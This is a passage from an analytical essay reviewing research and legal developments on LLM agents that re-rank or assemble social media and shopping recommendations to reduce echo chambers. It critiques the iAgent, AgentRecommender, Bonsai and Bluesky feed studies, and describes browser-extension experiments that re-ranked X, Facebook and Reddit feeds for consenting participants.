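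This is good news for agents that work in the user's browser, including the kind that would rearrange Ana's videos or open further pages for her. Its effect on agents that log in from a company's servers is less clear. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the courts ruled against a company that combined people's social media accounts, and the judges in the Amazon case didn't treat that decision as settling the matter either way. They also limited their ruling to the assistant's dealings with Amazon.com. They did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" or rule out other claims, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes.

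Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It had just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. An agent may therefore be legal under computer intrusion laws but still be blocked by the site, and its user may be in breach of the site's terms. The case against Perplexity has gone back to the lower court, so the contract question remains open.

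Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see passwords. Security is a reasonable concern for any site whose customers give software access to their accounts. But Constantin reports that Amazon also objected that agents bypass its personalisation and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Bypassing personalisation is the reason someone who wants to see beyond their own history would use an agent. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider struggle over who controls the shopping experience and the relationship with the customer. A social network that sells advertising in its feed would have a similar motive to keep agents out.

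### Phones, cost and delay

Much of this assumes a web browser on a computer. Phones generally keep apps separate, so a program that Ana installs can't rearrange the feed inside the Facebook or TikTok app the way an extension rearranges a web page. She would have to use the website or read the agent's feed in another app. Either is a nuisance, so people who mostly use social media on their phones may not bother.

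Reading every post with an LLM also takes time and money. Based on Nyhan's figures, the average participant saw roughly 270 Facebook posts a day. An agent that chose each of these from ten candidates would read about 2,700 posts a day for one person. Lazar and colleagues accept that LLMs are less efficient than recommenders that engineers have refined for two decades, but they expect costs to keep falling.

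To limit the delay, Meta had its small model score a whole list in one step, which took about a third of a second. The model ran alongside Meta's other ranking software, so the feed slowed by much less. Meta rejected a model nearly nine times larger because it would have been too slow and needed too much memory. An outside agent can't start until the platform's page has loaded, and each further page adds to the wait. The agent can do some of the work in advance, as RecCycle does, or prepare a political digest overnight. That would suit Ana's request better than a search for breaking news.

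People also have to make the effort to use an agent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that few users give any instructions, and that the rest will mostly get the ordinary ranking. Outside agents have the same problem, because people have to install something first.

European law gives people another option that takes less effort. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed of the accounts someone follows is one way to do this. It wouldn't do much for Ana's request, since Facebook's chronological feed contained no more from the other side than the ranked one did. An agent could use the unprofiled feed as a second source of candidates, but the rule doesn't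 require platforms to give agents access. The EU's Digital Markets Act does require some services to work with outside ones. Lazar and colleagues noted in 2025 that this requirement covered only messaging apps, although the EU had agreed to consider extending it to social media.

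## Does an agent that re-ranks the platform's list reduce echo chambers?

An agent that reorders the list already on screen needs less access than any other kind. *iAgent* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests two versions of such an agent and concludes that the better one, i²Agent, reduces echo chambers and acts as a "protective shield" for its user. (This Rutgers-led team is not the one that tested Meta's controls.) The experiments give fairly good evidence that an LLM can pick out the item a person asked for from a short list. The evidence about echo chambers is much weaker, because neither of the paper's two measures detects whether a list is narrow.

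### One request, step by step

In the paper's worked example, a reader wants a break from their daily routine and asks for a feel-good, predictable book about "athletic fashions for everyday people". The first version of the agent, iAgent, passes this request to a parser, which prompts an LLM to describe a suitable book without naming one. The output describes a light-hearted story with warm humour, a sense of community and characters who learn to accept themselves.

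The parser can also search the web. It wrote a sensible query for this request, but Google's results included an article about a perimenopause novel and a passage on Jim Crow laws. To make their results easier to reproduce, the researchers sometimes skipped the search tool and relied on the LLM's own knowledge.

A second prompt, the re-ranker, receives the parser's notes, the titles and descriptions of ten candidate books, and the reader's history, which in this example included several mysteries. *Love Handles*, a romantic comedy, started in fifth place, behind books such as *Ritual: A Very Short Introduction*. The re-ranker correctly moved it to first, since it was the book the reader had actually chosen. *A Merry Little Christmas* rose from tenth to third, and *Eternal Now*, a book of sermons, fell from eighth to last.

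LLMs sometimes drop items from a list or invent new ones, so the software compares the new list with the original and, if the items differ, has the re-ranker try again. On Amazon books, this check cut the error rate from 7.77% to 0.03% for iAgent and from 12.21% to 0.4% for i²Agent. The researchers attribute i²Agent's higher rate to its longer prompts. The check doesn't measure whether the new order is good, and it prevents the agent from adding a book that the platform didn't offer.

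The second version adds a profile of the user. To build it, the software shows an LLM one item the person chose and one random item, and the LLM guesses which the person would want. The software then gives the LLM the answer and any review the person wrote, and the LLM writes or revises the profile. In the published example, the LLM guessed a textbook on film sound, but the reader had picked a book called *Sidewinder* and praised its "lots of twists and turns". From those five words, the LLM inferred a taste for thrillers and mysteries. It also speculated that the reader might read at night and discuss books in online clubs.

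When a request arrives, another prompt extracts the parts of the profile and history that seem relevant. Xu and colleagues call the result dynamic memory. For the feel-good request, this prompt produced a description of someone who enjoys "feel-good narratives with a focus on community and humor" and probably likes light romance, but it left out the thrillers. The re-ranker then uses this description along with the parser's notes and the full history.

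In this case the request outweighed the reader's past choices. If the reader had asked for another book full of twists, the same steps would have moved thrillers to the top.

### Can the agent find the right item?

Xu and colleagues found no dataset that paired people's choices with requests of this kind, so they made one, called InstructRec. It draws on Amazon reviews of books and of films and television, Goodreads book reviews, and Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. The number of users ranges from 2,950 for Yelp to 11,734 for Goodreads.

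For each choice, an LLM received the person's review and a random persona to imitate, and had to write a request that could have led to that item. The personas were meant to vary the style of the requests. They probably explain why the reader who wanted *Love Handles* compares a good book to the work of a filmmaker and complains about "car-centric society", which few real customers would do in a request.

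In each test, the agent ranked the last item the person chose alongside nine random others. A random order would put the chosen item first 10% of the time and in the top three 30% of the time. The table gives HR@1, the percentage of tests in which each method put the chosen item first.

| Method | Uses the request? | Amazon books | Amazon films | Goodreads | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
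| SASRec | No | 11.08 | 34.52 | 18.52 | 12.59 |
| AgentCF | No | 14.24 | 25.90 | 21.61 | 13.36 |
| BGE-Rerank | Yes | 25.36 | 25.44 | 17.26 | 33.05 |
| EasyRec | Yes | 30.70 | 34.96 | 13.94 | 32.41 |
| iAgent | Yes | 31.89 | 38.19 | 23.56 | 37.40 |
| i²Agent | Yes | 35.11 | 46.43 | 30.97 | 39.22 |

The paper reports that i²Agent improved accuracy by an average of 16.6% over the best rival method. This headline figure is the mean of the relative gains on four accuracy measures in each of the four datasets. On Amazon books, for example, HR@1 was 35.11% for i²Agent and 30.70% for EasyRec, a gain of 4.4 percentage points, or 14% in relative terms. The relative gains ranged from 3% for HR@3 on Yelp to 43% for HR@1 on Goodreads.

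Some of the baselines were weak. SASRec, a standard recommender that predicts the next item from the order of earlier ones, was barely better than chance on Amazon books. It had little to learn from, because it received only item numbers, not titles or descriptions, and the dataset averages 1.7 interactions per book. A large online bookshop would have far more data. But sparse data doesn't fully explain the weak results, since SASRec reached only 18.52% on Goodreads, which has about 11 interactions per book.

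SASRec and AgentCF, which uses LLM agents to simulate both users and items, also didn't receive the request. The fairer comparison is with EasyRec and BGE-Rerank, which match the text of the request to the text of each item. i²Agent beat the better of these two by 4 to 14 percentage points, but it also used the person's history, which they did not. The experiment didn't test a plain LLM given the request, the history and the ten items, with no parser or profile, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the agent's design rather than from using an LLM at all. The profile and dynamic memory that i²Agent adds to iAgent do seem to help, since i²Agent did better on all four datasets.

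A review written after reading a book can reveal more about the book than the person knew when choosing it. To address this problem, Xu and colleagues had an LLM use each request to choose between the right item and one random item. They kept every request for which the LLM chose wrongly, and an equal number for which it chose correctly but with low certainty. They discarded, for instance, a request for a book on the construction of Second World War submarines, with detailed photos and drawings.

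Some clues survived this filter. Using only the request and the items' text, BGE-Rerank found the right business on Yelp 33% of the time, more than three times the rate expected by chance. In *When Memory Takes Gradients*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested their own system on the same data but excluded the requests from its training because they derive from the hidden item. A real request would also describe what the person wants, so clues aren't a flaw in themselves. The filter may have made the test harder than real use by keeping every misleading request. Still, people asking for a book they haven't read would probably give the agent fewer clues.

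Later work by other researchers supports the claim that the agent can follow requests. *R2QRec* (2026) tested i²Agent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, again with nine random alternatives. The agent's NDCG@5 was 52.6% on Yelp, 56.5% on films and 54.3% on Amazon books, compared with about 29% for a random order. *ReMem* (2026) also describes iAgent's results as competitive on several datasets.

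But a newer agent, MemRec, beat i²Agent on all three datasets in the *R2QRec* comparison, with scores of 67.6%, 67.7% and 62.9%. MemRec gives the LLM a summary of what similar users liked, whereas i²Agent deliberately uses only the user's own record. *MemRec* (2026) argues that an agent with an isolated memory misses useful signals, especially about people with little data. MemRec's higher scores weaken Xu and colleagues' case for isolation, at least for accuracy. Using other people's behaviour could either reduce echo chambers or worsen them. It might lead the agent to pick out a talk on beekeeping for Ana, or it might make everyone's lists more alike, as it did in Chaney's simulations.

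### The advertisement test

Xu and colleagues describe echo chambers in recommenders as the result of repeatedly recommending similar items. Their first measure of the problem, however, is about advertisements. They inserted an item from a different dataset into each list, such as a film among books, and treated it as an unwanted ad. The score depends on r, the ad's position after re-ranking:

FR@k = 1 if r > k
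FR@k = 0 if r ≤ k

FR@1 is the share of lists, across all tests, in which the ad did not come first. On Amazon books, i²Agent scored 77.15% and EasyRec 68.41%.

Both scores are worse than chance. FR@10 was almost zero for every method, so the ad was nearly always in the top ten, as it would be in a list of ten items. Ordering ten items at random would put the ad first in 10% of lists, giving scores of 90% on FR@1, 70% on FR@3 and 50% on FR@5.

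| Method | Books, FR@1 | Books, FR@3 | Books, FR@5 | Yelp, FR@1 | Yelp, FR@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90 | 70 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| AgentCF | 58.02 | 50.04 | 41.32 | 71.30 | 52.01 |
| ToolRec | 70.13 | 66.61 | 62.41 | 72.64 | 53.29 |
| EasyRec | 68.41 | 64.32 | 60.30 | 76.45 | 57.16 |
| iAgent | 71.98 | 67.82 | 60.74 | 78.24 | 56.17 |
| i²Agent | 77.15 | 70.15 | 64.05 | 87.69 | 84.00 |

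On books, i²Agent put the ad, which was for a film, first in 23% of lists, more than twice as often as a random order would. It kept the ad out of the top three about as often as chance would and out of the top five more often, so the ad landed in the bottom half of most lists. The high share of first places may be because a film can suit the mood of a request as well as a book can, particularly if the user mentions filmmakers.

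i²Agent did much better on Yelp, where it kept the ad out of the top five 84% of the time. Even there, it put the ad first slightly more often than a random order would. The agent did beat the other methods in this test, but on books Xu and colleagues' conclusion that it effectively removes unwanted ads is too strong.

Demoting ads may be useful, but even a perfect score at it wouldn't show that the agent reduces echo chambers. If the ad is a film listed with nine books, moving it to the bottom makes the top of the list more uniform. Counted by product type, the full list has a topic entropy of 0.47 bits, which would fall to zero if the agent removed the film.

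### Does it recommend less popular items?

The second measure is more relevant to echo chambers, because concentration on popular items is one way a whole population's choices can narrow. Xu and colleagues argue that i²Agent recommends more varied items because it builds each profile from one person's feedback instead of learning from everyone's data. This is plausible, although an LLM may itself be biased towards famous titles, which appear more often in its training text.

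To test the idea, they multiply ordinary accuracy scores by a weight that depends on popularity:

P-score = (1 − σ(fᵢ)) × score

Here fᵢ is the frequency of item i in the dataset, and the score can be any accuracy measure, such as HR@3. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0.5 towards 1 as x increases from zero, so popular items get a lower weight.

As published, this formula does not separate popular items from obscure ones well. If fᵢ is a count, an item that appears once has a weight of 0.27 and one that appears five times has a weight of 0.007, so finding anything but the rarest items earns almost no credit. If fᵢ is an item's share of all interactions, it is usually so close to zero that nearly every item has a weight of about 0.5.

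In both cases the weight is at most 0.5, so the highest possible P-HR@3, the weighted version of HR@3, is 50%, and a random order would score at most 15%. But the paper reports a P-HR@3 of 64.70% for i²Agent on Amazon books, which is even higher than its unweighted HR@3. The researchers must have calculated the scores differently from the published formula.

| Method, Amazon books | HR@3 | P-HR@3 | P-HR@3 ÷ HR@3 |
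|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRec | 30.60 | 36.74 | 1.20 |
| AgentCF | 34.16 | 41.10 | 1.20 |
| EasyRec | 48.87 | 59.28 | 1.21 |
| iAgent | 48.99 | 59.51 | 1.21 |
| i²Agent | 53.51 | 64.70 | 1.21 |

However they were calculated, the popularity-weighted scores on books are about 1.2 times the unweighted scores for every method. With the same weighting, a random order would score about 36%, almost the same as ToolRec, an agent that uses search and ranking tools. If i²Agent were unusually good at finding obscure books, its ratio of weighted to unweighted scores should stand out, but before rounding it is slightly below EasyRec's. The ratios are also nearly identical across methods on films and on Goodreads. The only hint of an advantage is on Yelp, where the ratio is 1.11 for i²Agent and 1.08 for EasyRec. i²Agent's higher popularity-weighted scores therefore mostly reflect its better accuracy, which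 the main results had already established.

The measure also scores only the position of the one item the person chose, so it makes no difference whether the other items near the top are bestsellers or books that hardly anyone has read. Researchers could learn more by comparing the average popularity of the top three items before and after re-ranking.

### Random candidates

iAgent is supposed to re-rank a platform's list. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the University of California San Diego and Meta, points out that iAgent's test lists contain one right answer and nine random items, and that no platform had ranked them.

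This makes the task easier. *Love Handles* was the only book in its list with "romantic comedy" in the title, and the other books included the sermons and the introduction to ritual. A bookshop's recommender might have offered this reader ten romantic comedies, and the agent would have had to choose among them.

A test on random lists, like Xu and colleagues', also can't show whether an agent would harm a good ranking, because the lists have no useful order to begin with. A good platform ranking already has some of the right items near the top, and an agent can push them down. In the test that Xia and colleagues designed, a recommender first ranks 50 candidates using the behaviour of many users, and an LLM then refines the order, so it can make the ranking worse as well as better. The items the person didn't choose are mostly popular, which makes them harder to rule out.

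The problem is more serious for echo chambers, because nine random books from a catalogue of about 121,000 make a very varied list, with no narrowing for the agent to undo. Xu and colleagues report that the top of the list changed almost every time i²Agent re-ranked it, which they take as a sign of personalised re-ranking. But randomly shuffling ten items would also change the top one 90% of the time. A fairer test would start with a list that a platform had narrowed, such as the list of eight football items, one on cooking and one on tax. The agent could then move cooking and tax into the first three places, and the researchers could measure the change.

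The variety of topics in the top three could already be calculated for Goodreads, because its records include each book's genre, but the paper doesn't report it. Political variety would be harder to measure, since the datasets don't label items by viewpoint.

Repeated use is also untested. Feedback loops build up over many rounds, but each test of i²Agent covers a single choice, and the researchers ran only one round of feedback to build the profile. Over several months, an agent that at first corrects the platform's list might come to favor its user's past choices as heavily as the platform did, or it might gradually broaden the platform's own lists.

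Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture satisfaction or long-term engagement. They also report gains for both more and less active users, but again only in accuracy. Nobody used the agent in any of these tests. An LLM wrote the requests by imitating people's reviews, and those people never saw the re-ranked lists.

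## Can an agent that looks beyond the platform's list do more?

If a video site offers someone ten films, all from the 1990s, an agent can't get one from the 1970s by reordering the list. It has to look elsewhere. It could follow the site's own links from film to film or, on a network that publishes its posts openly, search the posts directly. Sato tested the first approach in a simulation in September 2026. Other researchers have tried the second with real users on the social network Bluesky.

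### Following the platform's links

Sato's AgentRecommender starts from the page of a single item, such as a film, where the site shows ten related films. The software gives an LLM the ten titles and the user's request, and the LLM chooses one film to open. The software loads that film's page in the background and adds its ten related films to a pool. The LLM then chooses another film from the pool, and the cycle repeats up to eight times. The pool can reach a maximum of 90 films if the lists don't overlap. The LLM then picks the ten that best fit the request, based on their titles and information from its training.

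Suppose Ana opens the page for *Jurassic Park* (1993) and wants five films from before 1990 and five later ones. All ten related films on the page are from the 1990s. The LLM agent opens *Terminator 2* (1991), which it can identify as the sequel to an older film. That page lists *The Terminator* (1984), *Aliens* (1986) and eight more films from the 1990s. The agent then opens *Aliens*, whose page adds *Alien* (1979), *Blade Runner* (1982) and *Predator* (1987). After opening only two more pages, the agent has found five films from before 1990 and more than enough later ones to give Ana an even split.

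In this example, the agent had to find a film that connected the two periods. If it had opened *Independence Day* (1996), it might have found only more films from the 1990s. The old films it found are also all science fiction, because each link led to a similar film. Ana's recommendations would cover a wider range of dates but might not include any musicals.

### Results on films, music and shopping

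Sato ran the system on film ratings from MovieLens, listening records from the music service LastFM, and reviews of home and kitchen products on Amazon. Each test used 100 randomly chosen users and started from the last item in each user's record. One film test required exactly five films released by 1989 and five released later. Sato removed the release years from the titles, so the LLM had to estimate each film's age. In two other tests, the goal was to include as many genres as possible. The Amazon test required five products below the median price of $19.99 and five at or above it.

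| Goal for a list of ten | Platform's list | Re-ranked by iAgent | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five old films and five new | 0% of lists | 0% | 68% |
| Number of film genres | 5.51 | 5.51 | 8.94 |
| Number of music genres | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.34 |
| Five cheaper products and five dearer | 16% of lists | 16% | 64% |

iAgent was bound to tie with the platform. The scores count the whole list, and reordering ten items doesn't change which ten they are. The test therefore confirms the limit of re-ranking but understates its value. A list of four old films and six new ones counts as a failure, yet a re-ranker could move all four old films to the top, where people are more likely to notice them. Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, found that users of one Bluesky feed were four times as likely to like a post in first place as one that never rose above fifth. That feed simply lists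 posts from newest to oldest, so the difference doesn't come from an algorithm putting the most appealing posts first.

AgentRecommender also did much better than a random selection would. Because the price threshold is the median, ten products chosen at random would split evenly in about

252 / 1,024 = 25%

of cases, where 1,024 is the number of ways to label ten products cheap or dear and 252 is the number with five of each. The platform's 16% was only moderately below chance, while the agent's 64% was far above it. Random choice would not beat 25% on the film test either.

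The genre scores are easier to raise. A film can belong to several genres, so the LLM can cover more genres by choosing films that belong to many. Ten random films would probably cover a good number of genres too, but Sato doesn't report how many.

More seriously, none of the scores measures whether anyone would want the items. Sato expects them to stay relevant because they are only a few links from the starting page, and suggests telling the LLM to choose only items related to that page. Both ideas are reasonable, but a page eight links from *Jurassic Park* can have little to do with the film. More variety often means less accuracy, so a hit rate alongside these scores would have shown how much accuracy the user was losing.

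It's also unclear how much the LLM's choice of pages contributed, because the experiment didn't include a simpler program that opened pages at random and left only the final selection to the LLM. Opening a single extra page already produced a large improvement in all four tests, so the method may still be useful where delay or a site's request limits are a concern. Results generally improved as the number of pages rose to 16, except on Amazon, where success levelled off at around 60%. Sato attributes this to the difficulty of guessing a price from a product's name, which would make it hard for the LLM to pick out the cheap products in a larger pool.

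The same problem could arise with politics. Sato mentions balancing political parties as a use for the system but didn't test it.

The platform in these tests was a simulation too. Sato built it with a standard form of collaborative filtering, and no person used the resulting lists. Sato also set the goal of mixing old and new films, which the users in the datasets had not asked for. The results therefore show that an agent can carry out a request for variety, but not that people would make one.

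### Building a feed from open posts

*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a limit of re-ranking that Bluesky's custom feeds avoid because they can show any public post on the network. Greenwood and Garg cite a related warning from Piccardi's team that a browser extension can push posts down more easily than it can bring new ones up.

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, describe a system that builds a custom feed from a written request. It works in four stages:

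1. **Planning.** An LLM reads the request and suggests sources, along with rules about what to include or limit. It can draw on a database of 1,277 existing feeds, 300 lists and 205 "starter packs", which are sets of accounts that someone has put together for newcomers. It can also suggest searches, and the user can change any of its suggestions.
2. **Sourcing.** The software collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back four days, and looks for new ones every half hour.
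3. **Curating.** An LLM scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's preferences. The software removes posts that score 0.
4. **Ranking.** The software orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, and the user chooses how much each one matters. Popularity is likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies.

The first stage largely determines how broad the feed can be. If Ana asks for posts about a tax vote and the LLM suggests only lists of left-wing commentators, the later stages will have few conservative posts to score. Bonsai shows her the suggested sources, so she could notice this and add others. The popularity term can bring back popularity bias, but Ana can choose a setting that gives the term less weight.

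Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. The feeds mostly matched the requests. Seven annotators judged 60 posts each, from 14 of the feeds. They rated 70% of the posts relevant and thought Bonsai should have excluded 7%.

### What did people ask for?

The Bonsai users mostly asked for more of what they liked, though often across several subjects. Twenty of the 36 feeds covered two or more topics, such as quantum computing, machine learning and European politics. The other 16 each covered one, such as college basketball or video game development. One participant asked for variety, but in subjects they already knew they enjoyed. They chose music, biking, meditation and architecture because their current feed didn't cover them.

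One participant was pleased to get articles from newspapers they didn't usually follow, and another saw posts from people they "never would have encountered" otherwise. El Malki and colleagues rely on the participants' own accounts and didn't measure the variety of anyone's feed before and after.

For fifteen feeds, participants also told Bonsai to filter out or reduce some kind of content. One person wanted to avoid "outrage-farming content" and "really political takes", and another wanted no news, politics or controversy at all. A third asked for neutral, trustworthy sources, then added that a little liberal bias was fine but they didn't want conservative outlets. In the requests that El Malki and colleagues quote, no one asks for political views they disagree with. All but one of the participants were academics, so other groups might ask for different things.

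Even people who ask for something new may not enjoy it. One participant requested accounts followed by the people they already followed, and more users from their local area. Bonsai didn't have the data to find either, but it suggested sources anyway. The participant found the resulting feed overwhelming because everything in it came from strangers. They later built a feed about print media and zines, and liked that better. The first feed might have worked with better data, since people have some reason to trust a recommendation from a friend's network.

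Broadening a feed this way also takes effort. Four participants worked hard on their feeds and thought the effort worthwhile. Five made few changes and were satisfied. The remaining six found their first feed inadequate and either gave up on it or built another. One participant wanted more control over the feed but also wanted "to continue to be lazy".

### Can an interview help?

People may leave things out of a request because they haven't thought of them. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM interview people about the feed they wanted. It asked first about the feed's purpose, then about topics, and finally about qualities such as tone. After each answer, the person rated how important that preference was. The LLM then wrote a detailed description, which the system used to filter and rank up to 20,000 Bluesky posts.

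The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States who regularly used X. Everyone first wrote a description of a feed in their own words. Half, chosen at random, then took the interview, while the other half received written advice and wrote a second description. Each person compared the top 20 posts from their first and second feeds without being told which was which.

Of those who took the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% their first feed, and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and 50% of those in the first. Written advice made little difference; 33% preferred the second feed and 28% the first.

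The interview often improved a feed by narrowing it. One person had asked for sports news and got a lot of soccer. The LLM asked which sports they cared about, and they named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. The new feed excluded almost everything else, and they much preferred it. But many people who preferred their first feed complained that the interview had made the second too narrow. One called it "extremely repetitive". The study's instruction to choose one type of feed probably contributed to this.

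An agent for someone like Ana would need to handle requests for a balance between kinds of content, which this system couldn't do because it scored each post separately, as X's ranking model does. A request for "politics from more than one side" applies to the whole list, so the software has to consider the posts together. AgentRecommender does this when its LLM chooses the final ten. Bonsai's LLM scores posts one at a time, so it would have the same difficulty as the interview system, unless the user built the balance into the choice of sources.

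Asking for neutrality doesn't solve the problem either. One participant in the interview study wanted "unbiased news" from reliable sources. The LLM turned this into a description that favoured calm factual reports, penalised partisan takes and gave pure opinion a score of zero. The participant may have got what they wanted, but the feed would contain few arguments from either side, so it could reduce exposure to one-sided material without adding opposing views.

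### Feeds in everyday use

*Paper Skygest* describes a feed that Greenwood and Garg launched on Bluesky in March 2025 for people who want to keep up with research. The feed shows posts about academic papers from the accounts a person follows. It finds them by looking for journal links and certain keywords, without an LLM. Over 1,000 people use it each day. Roughly half of those who tried it more than five times barely returned after the first week, but most of the others were still using it almost as often 16 weeks later.

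In the week after people first opened the Paper Skygest feed, the share of their Bluesky likes that went to posts about papers rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points. The 796 users measured were already liking some research posts. There was no control group, and people may have tried the feed because they had just become more interested in papers.

Paper Skygest can recover a post that Bluesky's main feed buried. But it draws on accounts the user already follows, so it can't normally introduce anyone from outside their circle. For example, an economist who follows only economists will see more economics. On large platforms, social ties seem to narrow what people see more than ranking does, so a feed limited to those ties leaves the larger cause in place. Skygest's users seem happy with this narrow focus, and one welcomed it because their home feed "had descended into full politics".

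Open access also doesn't guarantee that people will use the feeds others build. Zhou and colleagues analysed 88,302 custom feeds on Bluesky and found that only 49,069 had any subscribers, estimated from likes. Among those, the median feed had three subscribers, and 121 had more than 1,000. Most custom feeds select posts by matching keywords. The researchers also interviewed 24 people who run feeds, many of them for hobbies, fan communities or professions. Only one used a personalised algorithm. A few had designed feeds that counter popularity bias, including one that shows art by people with few followers.

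MySky, a newer feed on Bluesky, has a much larger audience. AT Protocol's *MySky* reports over 60,000 daily users by September 2026. The feed looks for posts beyond the accounts a person follows, including posts those accounts have liked and posts popular across the network. By default it gives equal weight to predicted engagement and to how constructive a post is, and users can change both weights. Its final step stops one author or topic from filling the feed. The interview system had no rule of this kind for the list as a whole. The developers plan to let people describe their ideal feed in words, but this feature was still "coming soon" in September.

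Bluesky is developing its own LLM app, Attie, which builds feeds from plain-language requests. It was open only to invited users when The Next Web (2026) reported its launch in March. Bluesky's AI feed builder was still in beta testing in September, according to Zhou and colleagues. One sample prompt on Attie's website asks for electronic music and experimental sound "from people in my network", so even this advertised use starts from the user's existing tastes and network.

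## What happens when real people's feeds are re-ranked from outside the platform?

Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, but most people use platforms that don't. To change what people see on X, Facebook and Reddit, researchers have had to alter the feed in the user's browser. Two large experiments did this during the 2024 US presidential campaign. In both, people's feelings about the political parties shifted slightly in the direction the researchers intended. Smaller studies have let people choose what the software promotes.

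### Changing a feed inside the browser

A preprint by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the shorter experiment, which ran for ten days on X. The final version appeared in *Science* in 2025 under a new title.

Participants installed an extension for Chrome or Edge. When someone opens X's "For You" feed, X's server sends the browser a batch of about 35 posts, including ads. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and passes it to the researchers' server. There, a small language model picks out the political posts in about half a second. A larger one, GPT-3.5, then checks the text of each political post, along with any quoted post or link preview, for eight attitudes:

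- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for undemocratic candidates
- support for political violence
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have contact with the other side
- rejection of facts that favour the other side

A post that expresses at least four of these counts as hostile. To reduce someone's exposure, the server moves each hostile post down the feed by

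position × number of attitudes × 10

places. A post in fifth place that expresses four of the attitudes therefore drops 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 places. The server returns the new order, and the page displays it as if it had come from X. All this adds about three seconds when someone first opens the feed, during which X's loading symbol keeps turning. The control group had the same delay, so slower loading can't explain any difference between the groups.

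Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that the team removed nothing from people's feeds because removal might raise concerns about censorship. But the average participant saw 158 posts a day, so most would never reach a post that had dropped 200 places, and for them re-ranking had almost the same effect as removal.

### Ten days on X

Piccardi's team recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. All of them used X on a computer, and at least 5% of the posts in their feeds were about politics or social issues. The extension only recorded what they saw for the first three days, then re-ranked their feeds for a week. Before the re-ranking began, about one post in ten was hostile by the researchers' definition.

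The study consisted of two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the treatment group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group. In the other, with 529 people, the treatment group saw 23% more. The extension couldn't search X for extra hostile posts, so the server took them from the feeds of other participants with the same politics.

The day after their experiment ended, participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party's supporters, from 0 to 100 degrees. People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees cooler (0.17 to 4.79). Either effect could therefore be close to zero or nearly twice as large as estimated. But the two experiments support each other, because feelings moved in opposite directions,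 as the researchers had predicted. In short surveys inside the feed, the effects were 3.24 and 2.56 degrees in the same directions.

Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of these effects with about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. Nobody checked whether the effects lasted beyond the following day, so the experiment doesn't show that a week of re-ranking can undo three years of change. The emotional effects seem to have been brief. While using the re-ranked feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower, but there was no significant difference in emotions in the survey afterwards.

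The re-ranking had no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how much they liked and reposted, but it may still have reduced engagement. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed, compared with 4.96% in the control group. That rate is about a sixth lower, though the difference could be due to chance.

Afterwards, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X, and the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. So participants probably didn't report warmer feelings just because they knew what the researchers hoped to find.

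### Five algorithms on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested a wider range of changes on more people, and for longer. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose ranking algorithms that might reduce conflict, and a panel of experts judged the entries. The experiment included three algorithms from the competition and two that the organisers chose. It ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people in the final sample. The extension worked much like Piccardi's, but it could also delete posts, and the posts it added came from sources chosen in advance, not from other participants' feeds.

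The organisers' two algorithms rely on Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. *Uprank Bridging* scores each post or comment for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity, and sorts by the average. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also penalises harmful qualities:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and toxicity includes insults and threats. Suppose a nurse posts a moving story about a hospital closure and then calls the politicians responsible murderers. The post might score 0.6 for bridging and 0.5 each for divisive rhetoric and toxicity, which are subtracted at half weight, for a total of 0.6 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.1. A dry but polite explanation of hospital funding might score 0.3 for bridging and zero for the other two, so its total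 would be 0.3. *Uprank Bridging* would put the nurse's post first, while *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* would put the explanation first.

The three competition entries brought in posts from elsewhere:

- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict assumptions about liberals and conservatives, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also used posts with which the user would probably disagree, from sources the user would usually agree with.
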